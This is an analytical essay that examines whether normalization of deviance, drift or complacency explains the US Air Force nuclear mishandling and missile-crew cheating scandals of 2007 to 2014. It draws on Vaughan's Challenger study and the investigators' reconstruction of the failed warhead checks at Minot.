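# Normalization of deviance, drift and complacency as explanations of the US nuclear mishandling and cheating scandals, 2007 to 2014

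## The events from Minot in 2007 to Malmstrom in 2014

On August 30, 2007, a US Air Force bomber carried six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody involved knew they were aboard. In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that officers who control nuclear missiles in Montana had been cheating on their proficiency tests. In between, the service lost its two top leaders, reorganized its nuclear forces and failed several inspections. These events are a good test of accident researchers' theories about how organizations lose safeguards they once kept, partly because so many investigators examined them and published their findings.

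### The weapons and the people who watch them

The United States keeps its long-range nuclear weapons on bombers, submarines and silo-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which together make up the "triad". The Air Force runs the bombers and the ICBMs. The Navy runs the submarines and had no part in either scandal. Officials use "nuclear enterprise" to mean all the forces, staffs, depots and laboratories that keep and operate the weapons.

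The Pentagon defines nuclear surety as "nuclear weapon system safety, security and control", according to the Star Tribune's *Air Force nuclear unit in Montana fails inspection*. Its purpose is to ensure that nobody arms or launches a weapon, by accident or on purpose, without the president's authority. Inspectors regularly test each unit's surety, and a unit can fail the whole inspection because of one badly handled exercise.

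In 2013 the Air Force had 450 Minuteman III ICBMs, split among three wings at Minot in North Dakota, Malmstrom in Montana and F.E. Warren in Wyoming. Minot also has B-52 bombers, which is why it appears in both the bomber and the missile troubles. Malmstrom's wing had 150 silos and 15 launch control centers spread over 13,800 square miles, according to the 341st Missile Wing's *Malmstrom group commander relieved of command* (2013).

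The officers who stand watch in those launch control centers are called missileers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rebuilding the Missile Force* (2016), two officers work a 24-hour shift in an underground capsule that may be three hours' drive from the base, and one of them must be awake at all times. Because launching missiles isn't a practical way to train, their superiors judged them on simulator sessions and written tests of procedure, both held monthly at Malmstrom.

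### From Strategic Air Command to the Minot flight

For most of the Cold War, Strategic Air Command ran both the Air Force's bombers and its ICBMs, and nuclear deterrence was its main business. The Air Force dissolved it in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the Gulf War had shown how much commanders wanted bombers for conventional work. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel of outside advisers to the Defense Department, traces where the command's forces went. Air Combat Command, mostly a fighter organization, got the bombers, and Air Mobility Command got the refueling tankers. The ICBMs went first to Air Combat Command and then to Air Force Space Command. None of these three commands had nuclear operations as its central task.

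The bombers had come off daily alert in September 1991, and the United States was also cutting its deployed strategic warheads from more than 9,000 in the late 1980s to a limit of 2,200 by 2012.

By 2007 the Air Force was retiring the AGM-129 cruise missile. Crews at Minot were sending the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana under the wings of B-52s, with dummy payloads in place of the warheads, and had already shipped more than 200. On the morning of August 29, airmen took twelve missiles out of storage on two pylons, racks holding six missiles each. The missiles on one pylon still carried nuclear warheads, and every crew at Minot that should have checked the payload missed them. The loaded bomber stood on the tarmac overnight, flew to Barksdale the next morning, and sat there for about nine hours before a ground crew noticed the warheads.

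The usual figure of 36 hours for the incident comes from a Washington Post investigation, which the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *How warheads made an unplanned flight*. The article counts from just after 9 a.m. on August 29, when the airmen entered the bunker, to about 10 p.m. on August 30, by which time a supervisor at Barksdale had ordered the missiles secured. The aircraft had no special guard at either base. This was the first known flight of a nuclear-armed bomber over US airspace without special high-level authorization in nearly 40 years.

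The bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the weapons (*Misplaced Nukes*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2017), so an explosion was less likely than the incident might suggest. The realistic risks were theft, damage, or the release of toxic material from a broken warhead. Officials were alarmed that the safeguards had all failed together and that nobody had noticed the weapons were missing. The public found out on September 5, after service members leaked the story to the Military Times.

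### Taiwan, the dismissals and the new command

The second incident began in 2006, before the first, when the Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles ordinary military supplies, sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies from Minuteman missiles instead of the helicopter batteries it had ordered. The parts arm and fuse a nuclear warhead but contain no explosive or nuclear material. *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, 2008) dates the shipments to October and November 2006, while *Top Air Force Leaders Resign Following Nuclear Component Mishandling* (Miles, 2008) gives August. The task force's account is more detailed and distinguishes two separate shipments, so its dates are probably more reliable. The Air Force did not properly recover the parts until March 2008.

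Secretary of Defense Robert Gates responded on March 25, 2008, by appointing an admiral to investigate. On June 5 he announced that he had accepted the resignations of Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne and Chief of Staff General T. Michael Moseley. No service had ever lost its top civilian and its top officer at once. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008), Gates called Taiwan "the trigger" because this second incident persuaded him that the trouble was systemic. The Air Force had already relieved Minot's munitions squadron commander and then, in October 2007, the base's wing commander.

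Gates's task force wanted the Air Force to turn Space Command into a new strategic command. The Air Force instead created a separate one, Air Force Global Strike Command, which began operations in August 2009 and took charge of both the ICBMs and the nuclear bombers. Both forces were again under a command focused mainly on nuclear weapons, seventeen years after the Air Force had dissolved Strategic Air Command. The Air Force called its program of nuclear reforms "reinvigoration", and its leaders said from 2008 on that the nuclear mission was their first priority.

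### The missile crews in 2013 and 2014

In March 2013, inspectors rated Minot's 91st Missile Wing "marginal" on launch procedures, the equivalent of a D. The unit passed overall, and the Air Force publicly called the inspection a success. Privately, the deputy commander of the wing's launch crews told them that their force was suffering from "rot", in an email that Burns (2013) obtained for *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers*. The wing took 17 of its 150 launch officers off duty in April.

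That same month, a Minot officer opened the blast door of a launch control center for a cook delivering meals while the other officer napped. In May, a Malmstrom officer left one open for a maintenance team. Space Daily's *US officers left blast door open at nuclear missile posts* describes both cases. The officers broke a rule that allows one officer to sleep only if the blast door is shut, to keep intruders away from the launch controls.

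Malmstrom's 341st Missile Wing failed a surety inspection in August 2013. Air Force Global Strike Command's *341st Missile Wing receives unsatisfactory rating in inspection* attributes the failure to "tactical-level errors" in one exercise and says they were unrelated to command and control of the weapons. The wing had also failed inspections in 2008 and 2010. Inspectors returned in October and found no errors, according to the wing's *Malmstrom earns highest possible grade on Limited Nuclear Surety Inspection* (2013).

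On January 15, 2014, Deborah Lee James, the new Air Force secretary, and General Mark Welsh, the chief of staff, announced that 34 missileers at Malmstrom had shared answers to a monthly test or had known of the sharing and not reported it. Investigators had found the evidence while looking into illegal drugs. Welsh said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Press Briefing on the Status of Air Force Investigations* (2014) that the cheating took place in August and September 2013, within weeks of the wing's perfect score. By late March, 100 officers had come under suspicion, though the Air Force cleared nine of them.

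James at first called the affair a failure of some airmen and "not a failure of the nuclear mission". Two weeks later, after touring the missile bases, she described a systemic problem, Garamone reported in *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force*.

### The investigations

Later writers usually refer to the inquiries by the name of whoever led them.

| Inquiry | Led by | Date | Task |
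|---|---|---|---|
| Raaberg investigation | Maj. Gen. Douglas Raaberg, Air Combat Command | Autumn 2007 | Find out what happened at Minot and Barksdale, and why |
| Blue Ribbon Review | Maj. Gen. Polly Peyer, Air Force | Early 2008 | Review how the whole Air Force handles nuclear weapons |
| Welch report | Gen. Larry Welch (retired), Defense Science Board | February 2008, revised April | Identify the root and systemic causes of the Minot transfer |
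| Donald report | Adm. Kirkland Donald, head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program | May 2008 | Investigate the Taiwan shipment |
| Schlesinger report | James Schlesinger, former secretary of defense | September 2008 (Air Force) and December 2008 (whole Defense Department) | Recommend better management of nuclear weapons |
| Holmes investigation | Lt. Gen. Mike Holmes, Air Education and Training Command | January to March 2014 | Investigate the Malmstrom cheating |
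| Force Improvement Program | Lt. Col. Russell Williford, Global Strike Command | From February 2014 | Survey people in the missile force and propose changes |

In October 2008, Welch's panel also produced a *Final Report on Nuclear Weapons Inspections*, and it later produced an independent assessment of the Air Force's nuclear forces.

All of these people were insiders. Welch had been chief of staff of the Air Force, and Schlesinger had been secretary of defense. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* argues that Gates gave Schlesinger two jobs at once, to restore confidence in how the military handles its weapons and to bolster the credibility of the nuclear deterrent, and that the report drifted from the first into advocacy for the second. The criticism seems fair. When a panel with this brief concludes that the nuclear mission deserves more attention, that conclusion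 should carry somewhat less weight. The panel's factual findings, on who held which job and what crews did, are less affected.

### One decline or two?

Donald thought that Minot and Taiwan had a common origin in "the gradual erosion of nuclear standards and a lack of effective oversight". The Associated Press' *Nuclear Woes Began at Minot* comes close to giving Malmstrom the same origin when it describes a "recurring cycle of trouble and recovery".

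But the missile crews do not fit this explanation well. Welch's panel found in 2007 that the ICBM wings were still tightly focused on their nuclear mission, and that the neglect was mostly in the bomber force and at headquarters. A few months later Donald did find falling standards in the ICBM force, but the two may have been looking at different people, since Donald's case concerned supply and engineering rather than the crews on watch. By 2013 the crews' problem was hardly a lack of attention. Lyle, in *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force*, reports the head of Global Strike Command saying that commanders had become so fixed on perfection that they micromanaged their people and tested them constantly. If that is right, the Air Force may have had two different failures, and its attempt to fix the first may have helped cause the second.

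There are four main candidates for the cause:

- Organizational theory: people came, by small steps, to accept departures from their own rules or to stop expecting danger, without anyone deciding to be less safe.
- Money: the budget category for strategic forces fell by roughly 65 percent in constant dollars between 1990 and 2007, by the Schlesinger task force's count, and units short of people and equipment cut corners.
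- Leaders: commanders could have seen the problems and either fixed them or reported them upward, and did not, which was the ground Gates gave for holding them to account in 2008.
- Strategy: the end of the Cold War took much of the point out of the job, and the people doing it noticed, as the former launch officer Bruce Blair told Burns in 2013.

These four factors are hard to separate because the Soviet collapse came first and could have caused the other three. The years after 2009 are probably the best period for trying to separate them, since the Air Force by then had new leaders, a new command and a declared nuclear priority, and its missile crews still got into trouble.

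## Normalization of deviance in Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch

The best-known theory of how organizations lose their safeguards comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Vaughan spent most of the next ten years working out why NASA had launched it. She published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996 and an enlarged edition in 2015.

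Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because repeated departures have done no visible harm. People now use the phrase for almost any bad habit at work, but her meaning is narrower, as the history of one rubber seal shows.

### The seals and the standard they had to meet

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup, with putty packed in front to keep the heat off. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the shuttle was lost because the seals between the two lower segments of the right booster failed.

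Originally, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, let alone burn them, according to the Presidential Commission's history of the joint. NASA also had a general rule that most flight systems must be able to survive a failure and still end the mission safely, which for the joint meant having a working backup seal.

NASA relaxed the second standard first. A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed, and engineers at Marshall objected to the design in writing. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and stopped classifying the joint as having a backup. NASA headquarters waived the rule requiring a backup in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. Several managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

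### The damage, flight by flight

After each flight, engineers took the recovered boosters apart and inspected the seals. Thiokol and Marshall then had to report any problems at the flight readiness reviews for a later launch. These reviews consisted of up to five meetings at Marshall and a final one at headquarters. The Presidential Commission matched the records of these meetings to the damage. In the table, "field joints" are the joints between booster segments, and "nozzle joints" connect the nozzle to the case. Figures are the deepest erosion of a primary O-ring, in inches.

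| Flight | Launch | Field joints | Nozzle joints | Treatment at later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nov. 1981 | 0.053 | none | No mention before flight 3 |
| 6 | Apr. 1983 | none | heat marks | No mention before flight 7 |
| 10 | Feb. 1984 | 0.040 | 0.039 | First talk of "acceptable" erosion |
| 11 | Apr. 1984 | heat marks | 0.034 | Discussion at Marshall, no mention at headquarters |
| 12 | Aug. 1984 | 0.028 | 0.046 | First talk of "allowable" erosion |
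| 13, 14 | Oct., Nov. 1984 | none | none | Note that there was no damage |
| 15 | Jan. 1985 | 0.038 | gas past the seals | "Acceptable risk" |
| 16 | Apr. 12, 1985 | none | 0.068 | No mention on record |
| 17 | Apr. 29, 1985 | none | 0.171 | Special analysis, then "closed" |
| 18 | June 1985 | none | 0.023 | No mention on record |
| 19 | July 1985 | none | heat marks | Note that there was no erosion |
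| 20 | Aug. 1985 | none | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 21 | Early Oct. 1985 | none | none | Note that there was no erosion |
| 22 | Late Oct. 1985 | gas past two seals | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23 | Nov. 1985 | none | 0.039 | No "flight anomalies", at headquarters |
| 24 | Jan. 1986 | 0.004 | 0.011 | No "flight anomalies", at headquarters |

Challenger's last launch was the 25th shuttle flight. Inspectors found no damage on the early flights missing from the table, but they could not check flight 4, whose boosters were lost at sea. The commission's accounts of flight 22 disagree. According to the appendix, the booster manager reported the erosion at headquarters, but according to the main text, nobody mentioned it.

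In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes a five-step sequence that repeated from launch to launch. Engineers found damage and treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analyzed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle flew and came back, and the damage they had accepted became a precedent for the next decision.

Flight 10 is the clearest case. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a primary O-ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. Marshall therefore concluded in its problem report that erosion was no reason to delay future launches. The standard had thus changed from no erosion to no more than 0.090 inches, with a margin of about 5 percent.

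On flight 17, the worst primary seal lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and apparently never sealed at all. Gas also eroded the backup by 0.032 inches, which had not happened before. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, put a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle. The engineers then explained that the calculated maximum applied only if the primary ring had sealed, and that a leak test at 100 pounds per square inch could miss a bad seal because the putty hid it. They raised the test pressure to 200 pounds, told headquarters that the problem was closed, and kept flying. When flights 20 and 22 came back with 0.064 and 0.075 inches of erosion, the damage counted as "within experience", which by now included flight 17.

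The new test also made damage more common. Higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and the holes let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage increased from 12 percent at the lowest test pressure to 56 percent and then 88 percent as the pressure rose. Managers at Thiokol and Marshall told the commission they knew of this effect. They thought it more important to be certain the primary ring could seal.

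Over time, the engineers came to tolerate more kinds of problems: first some erosion, then gas getting past the primary seal, and finally erosion of the backup seal. The numbers don't quite show the erosion getting steadily deeper, because the worst pre-accident erosion in a field joint, the type of joint whose failure destroyed Challenger, was on flight 2.

### Vaughan's three causes

Vaughan explains the pattern with three causes, and argues that it took all three together. She calls the first the production of culture. The people who worked on the boosters built up a shared belief that the damage was an acceptable risk, and each safe return strengthened it. The engineers were not ignoring danger signals, in her account. The signals looked much less alarming as they arrived than they did after the accident, for three reasons:

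- Some signals were mixed. Damage on one flight was followed by flights with little or none, as happened after flight 12, and the engineers concluded that they understood the problem or had fixed it.
- Others were weak, because they seemed to come from circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Flight 15 probably belongs here. It launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest yet, and had the worst leakage of gas past the seals so far, but Thiokol also described the weather as the worst temperature change in Florida's history.
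- By late 1985 the signals had become routine. Some damage after a flight was what everyone expected, so it told them only that the boosters were behaving as usual.

Shuttle engineers also had an unusually high tolerance for anomalies, since the shuttle was experimental and parts of it performed unexpectedly on every mission. Commissioners were shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. A NASA document from 1981 explained that the words were used because some risk would remain after every possible fix, and engineers had to certify before each launch that they could accept it.

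Her second cause is the culture of production. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle program and made efficiency the measure of its success, and NASA's leaders responded by speeding up the launch schedule. Vaughan argues that nobody then had to order anyone to put the schedule before safety, because engineers learn in training to expect tight budgets, deadlines and compromise, and they took these conditions as normal. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. A failed parachute sank an expensive booster, whereas on the joints, he said, "we were just eroding O-rings".

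The third cause is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for how division of labor and hierarchy keep danger signals from people who could act on them, even when no one is hiding them. According to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan first planned only a paper on how an organization's structure "keeps people from knowing and understanding".

At the lowest level of the readiness reviews, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top review, the same material took up two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the engineers' doubts. Top officials relied on the project's own engineers for information, so they mostly confirmed what those engineers had already decided. Outside safety panels visited rarely and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had called it serious.

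The late discovery of the damage made this worse. Flight 17 flew on April 29, 1985, but Thiokol didn't find the damage until it took the nozzle apart on June 25, after flight 18 had passed its reviews and flown.

Vaughan goes too far, though, when she writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage. John Young, the chief of the Astronaut Office, called it "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's chief engineer testified that he would have insisted on work toward a new design in 1982 if he had known that the joint had no reliable backup. This arguably makes structural secrecy a stronger explanation than she claims, because it kept some people from learning the facts at all, not just from understanding what they meant.

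### Mistake or misconduct?

Vaughan first suspected deliberate misconduct, the opposite of what she later concluded. She was collecting cases of organizations that break rules, and Challenger "appeared to be a typical case of misconduct", as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published forty years after the accident. The commission's report seemed to describe what she calls "amorally calculating" managers, who knew the launch was dangerous, weighed the danger against the schedule, and took the chance. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the decision to Russian roulette.

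About a year into the project, Vaughan checked the three most controversial of the alleged rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions had followed the rules. Commissioners had misunderstood the launch constraint, for example, which Mulloy waived before every flight after it was imposed. They took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place and that the engineers had justified an exception.

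People involved in normalization of deviance don't think they are breaking a rule or trading safety away, so it differs from both knowing rule-breaking and amoral calculation.

Normalization of deviance is also different from carelessness, and Vaughan concluded that conformity caused the disaster. The engineers measured seal erosion to a thousandth of an inch and ran tests to find out how much a seal could withstand. NASA postponed launches so often that the press mocked it, and the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once caused a two-month delay themselves.

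The claim that everyone followed the rules is slightly overstated. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but according to the commission, Marshall did not. It also didn't enter the erosion on flight 2 in its problem-tracking system, though it entered other flight problems there.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem while a Thiokol team was still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, a member of that team, had proposed the closure to Thiokol's project director, but Russell testified that the idea had come from Marshall. When the commission asked why he would close an unsolved problem, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff then marked the problem closed by mistake, and the launch constraint never came up in Challenger's review. These events were sloppier than the process Vaughan describes, though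 they don't amount to a plot.

### The objection that power decided the launch

Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that managers' power decided the launch, and that Vaughan's talk of culture hides this. The events of January 27, 1986, the night before the launch, support his objection. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and Challenger lifted off with its O-rings at about 31°F. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the commission's view that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

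The engineers had a good case but presented it badly. That night the group compared temperatures only for flights that had come back with damage, and saw no pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights and found that three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above had damaged O-rings, compared with all four at 63°F or below. (These counts fit the commission's records only if they cover field joints alone.) In a bench test the previous year, an O-ring at 50°F had still not sprung back into contact with the metal after ten minutes.

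Vaughan replies that managers and engineers had made the decisions of the earlier years together and had agreed on them. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves drawn up the charts describing the erosion as acceptable. Even on the last night, the split was not simply between managers and engineers. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, and the commission called only the seven who opposed the launch to testify. After Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against launching, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He was the only one who objected to her interpretation.

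Vaughan's reply is convincing for 1984 but less so for the second half of 1985. On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering in a memo that a failed field joint could mean "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life". Vaughan argues that "catastrophe" was a routine category at NASA, applied to more than 700 shuttle parts. She is right about the word, but Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which doesn't sound like routine use of a category. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!" Ebeling later testified that he had wanted Thiokol to stop shipping motors and had said so, but "not to the right people".

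The dispute is partly about words. One engineer explained that he hadn't done more to stop the launch because he was "not of that grade structure". Vaughan counts this deference to rank as part of engineering culture, but it could just as well be called power. A more useful question is what the worried engineers would have done with a veto. In 1984 they would probably have let the shuttle fly, because they believed the seals were good enough, but on January 27, 1986, they would have stopped the launch. Culture therefore seems to better explain how NASA came to fly with damaged seals for years, while power seems to better explain the final decision.

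### Columbia

Vaughan ended her 1996 book by predicting another accident. NASA had moved some managers and let others retire early, but their successors would face the same budgets and deadlines. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing.

Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA had at first treated this as an in-flight anomaly and downgraded it only months before the accident. In *System Effects*, Vaughan recalls the shuttle program manager holding up a piece of foam at a press conference and saying, "We were comfortable with it."

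The Columbia Accident Investigation Board systematically compared the Columbia and Challenger accidents and found few differences. It identified the same three causes as Vaughan and concluded that NASA had never fixed them. For example, the presidential commission on Challenger wanted a safety office with its own money and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the safety staff at each center still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

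The board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker evidence than it looks, because she testified before the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*. Her prediction is stronger evidence, since she made it seven years before the accident and gave a reason that turned out to fit, though she set no date. She also conceded part of Perrow's argument. In *System Effects* she criticizes the first commission for overlooking managers' power over engineers, which stifled the engineers' contribution to crucial decisions.

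Vaughan's view of the theory has changed little. She told Stoltz (2018) that she had learned from Challenger "how the organizations we inhabit inhabit us". For her next major study she chose a contrasting case, air traffic control, where people mostly get things right. She told Columbia Magazine that at a NASA lunch after the report on the Columbia shuttle accident came out, a woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

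### Four tests for other cases

Researchers have applied the theory well beyond NASA. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases for its use in high-risk industries such as aviation, health care and oil. They found 147 papers, of which 33 met their criteria. The recurring themes were production pressure, culture, a growing tolerance of risk and the absence of bad consequences.

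But the 33 papers are better evidence of the theory's popularity than of its truth. Most are conceptual, and the reviewers used no formal tool to assess their quality because such tools don't suit conceptual work. Sedlar and colleagues also cite one study with counts, by Dillon and others, who found that shuttle staff reported fewer and fewer anomalies in the years before each accident. Dillon's team thinks people had stopped regarding the anomalies as worth reporting, but NASA's engineers also repaired some faults in those years, which would also have reduced the number of reports.

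Another problem is that the definition has shifted. Sedlar and colleagues describe people who repeatedly deviate from standard operating procedures and get used to the risk. Vaughan's engineers followed their procedures but accepted seal performance that departed from what they had originally expected. Under the looser definition, almost any shortcut counts, including one that everybody knows is forbidden.

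Vaughan gives no checklist, but her account implies four conditions that another case should meet:

1. The group had a standard before the departures began.
2. The departures recurred, and did no visible harm.
3. The group openly and in good faith redefined them as acceptable.
4. Each departure it accepted became the baseline for judging the next.

Challenger clearly meets the first two. It meets the third until mid-1985, when some engineers stopped believing the official charts. It meets the fourth for the nozzle joints, but for the field joints only in the looser sense that the engineers came to tolerate new kinds of damage.

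The third condition, open acceptance, best distinguishes the theory from similar ones. Workers who hide a shortcut still think of it as deviant. Those who quietly stop following a written procedure, which the organizational researcher Scott Snook calls practical drift, may never decide that the new way is acceptable, because the question never comes up. Open acceptance usually leaves records such as waivers, charts and minutes. At NASA these ran to more than 122,000 pages, and Vaughan could show who had accepted what, and on which date. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether a group changed its standard or stopped checking.

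## How the weapon checks at Minot failed

Investigators had to reconstruct from testimony how crews at Minot came to check nuclear missiles less carefully, because nobody there had recorded it as NASA's engineers had recorded nearly every step by which they came to accept damaged seals. Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007) sets out what more than 70 witnesses at Minot and Barksdale told him that September. The Air Force kept the report secret until Jane Vaynman obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request. She waited two years for it, as she recalls in *Minot AFB Investigation, meet FOIA* on Arms Control Wonk.

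### What the crews had to check

A cruise missile looks the same from the outside whether it holds a nuclear warhead or a dummy payload. To find out which, someone has to shine a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window and read the label inside. According to the Defense Science Board, four crews had to verify the payload, one after another, before a bomber could leave with missiles under its wings:

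- The breakout crew opened the storage shelter and checked every weapon in it, both for its payload and for whether it was in a safe condition. Nobody was to do anything else in the shelter until this crew had finished.
- The convoy crew verified the payload again, then hooked the missile trailer to a tow vehicle and took it to the aircraft.
- The crew chief, who looks after the aircraft on the ground, verified the payloads before accepting the load.
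- The aircrew checked the payload and safety of every missile on both pylons before accepting the aircraft.

A munitions control center also had to look up each pylon in a database before letting it move. The load crew that attached the pylons to the bomber confirmed that each missile's indicator read "safe", but a live missile can also be set to "safe", and Raaberg found that the crew's instructions didn't require it to look at the payload. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the Air Force's university, add that load crews had once done the full check. Somebody removed it from their checklist within the previous ten years, and it is unclear whether headquarters knew.

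It isn't certain that all four payload checks existed. The Defense Science Board holds that one checklist covered all nuclear-capable missiles, whatever was inside them. But Spencer and colleagues write that no technical order required Minot's crew chief to check missiles that everyone took to be inert, and that he had no training with nuclear weapons. Local practice only had him sign for the load. At Barksdale, a load team chief who knew nuclear weapons signed instead. The board cautions that it was describing the rules as it understood them, and that individual teams may have worked differently.

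### How the wrong pylon got onto the schedule

The mistake began with the paperwork, about two weeks before the flight. Minot's munitions squadron had planned to send two pylons, 203 and 377 (the last digits of their designations). A maintenance supervisor then replaced 203 with a third pylon, 358, because some of 358's parts would expire sooner. Crews replaced the warheads in 358 and 377 with dummy payloads and correctly left 203 alone.

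The Defense Science Board found that this change reached the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for their daily work. According to Raaberg, the squadron printed a weekly schedule that its officers signed but nobody followed. The shop chiefs instead worked from slides that a very junior airman prepared, and took notes on them at meetings. This shortcut was partly reasonable, since Spencer and colleagues report that the chiefs used it to avoid the complexity of the printed schedule and possible problems with classified information.

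The slides still listed 203. On August 22 the squadron used them to draw up the next week's work, which put 203 back on the wing's official schedule. On August 23 supervisors hurried through the last meeting where they could have caught the error, because planned work was about to cut power to their building. One of them copied the numbers 203 and 377 into his notes, and then from his notes onto a whiteboard.

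The sources disagree about which document had the change. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts it on the slides and not on the official schedule, and some passages in Raaberg read that way too. But Raaberg's day-by-day chronology puts it on the schedule and not on the slides. That matches the board's account, so it is probably right.

### August 29 and 30, step by step

According to Raaberg, the handling team opened the first shelter at 8:20 a.m. on August 29 and brought out package 377. A paper sign on each side read "TAC FERRY PACKAGE", which meant its missiles held dummy payloads for a ferry flight. At 8:49 the team opened the second shelter, where package 203 stood with four others. By 9:12 a driver had towed 203 outside.

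The Defense Science Board estimates that the breakout crew's check takes about 45 minutes. This one lasted at most 22 minutes, while the trailer was being hitched up. A sergeant testified that he had told two colleagues to check pylon 203, but one of them, who was new to the job, denied it and said his task was opening the doors. Another member of the team saw that a colleague had no flashlight or checklist in his hands and asked him whether the pylon was "good to go", and the colleague said it was.

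The driver who towed 377 admitted that he should have checked his own load as well. He skipped the check because he thought, correctly as it turned out, that this one "for sure was Tac Ferry".

One person at Minot knew that 203 was the wrong pylon. While the team was still at the shelters, the head of the missile maintenance bay told the deputy head of the handling section by phone that 203 had never come through her shop and wasn't ready. He promised to get back to her, then checked a schedule on a shared drive and didn't find 203 there. He called the team's chief, who said that the deputy had the wrong schedule and that the whiteboard listed 203. The deputy checked the whiteboard, decided that the chief was right, and never called her back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if he had called.

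The controller on duty did not open the database before he gave permission to move both pylons. He testified that he had no training in checking the status of ferry pylons, and his supervisor confirmed that he had never taught his controllers to do it. The database was correct, and when Raaberg's team looked at it later, it still listed a nuclear warhead in every missile on the pylon that had flown to Louisiana. Security cameras had also photographed both pylons on the way to the flight line, and only pylon 377 had signs on it.

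On the morning of August 30, the radar navigator of the Barksdale aircrew looked into one missile on the right-hand pylon, saw a dummy payload, and checked no others. All six warheads were under the left wing, so if he had picked one of the twelve missiles at random, he would have had an even chance of finding a warhead. He said his training had taught him to do only a spot check, and some members of his squadron agreed that this had become a habit. Most witnesses thought even a spot check should have included both pylons.

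Barksdale had sent a minimum crew, without the second navigator who could have checked the weapons, whereas Minot sent a full crew on its own ferry flights. No member of the Barksdale crew had ever touched a real cruise missile, and people in their wing spoke of ferrying "carcasses". In an emergency, the crew could have dropped the missiles to shed weight without knowing what they were dropping. Senator Carl Levin raised this possibility at the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

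The bomber took off at 8:40 a.m. and landed at 11:23. That evening, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a five-person team at Barksdale began what they thought was a routine unloading job. One of them noticed something wrong on the left pylon and called a supervisor, who shone a flashlight through the window and saw a warhead.

### What had changed before 2007

Most of the failures on those two days were extreme versions of what crews already did. The table compares the older practices with what investigators found. The first four rows come from the Defense Science Board and the last from Raaberg.

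| Safeguard | Older or required practice | Practice by August 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the shelter | About 45 minutes, before any other work | Convoy crew hooks up the trailer during the check |
| Marking of inert missiles | Placards on several sides and orange cones around the pylon | An 8 x 10 sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon |
| Change of custody | Serial numbers checked and a form signed at each handover | No form for bomber weapons, but still one for ICBM warheads |
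| "Verify" the payload | Look inside the missile | Some crews see no need for a physical check |
| Aircrew's check | Every missile | One missile, or a few |

Each change saved time or effort, and some had a reason behind them. The Air Force had stopped signing over bomber weapons because they moved only around the base, for exercises, while ICBM warheads regularly left the base for the silos. A 1978 custody form for aircraft was still on the Air Force's website, but Raaberg knew of nobody who used it.

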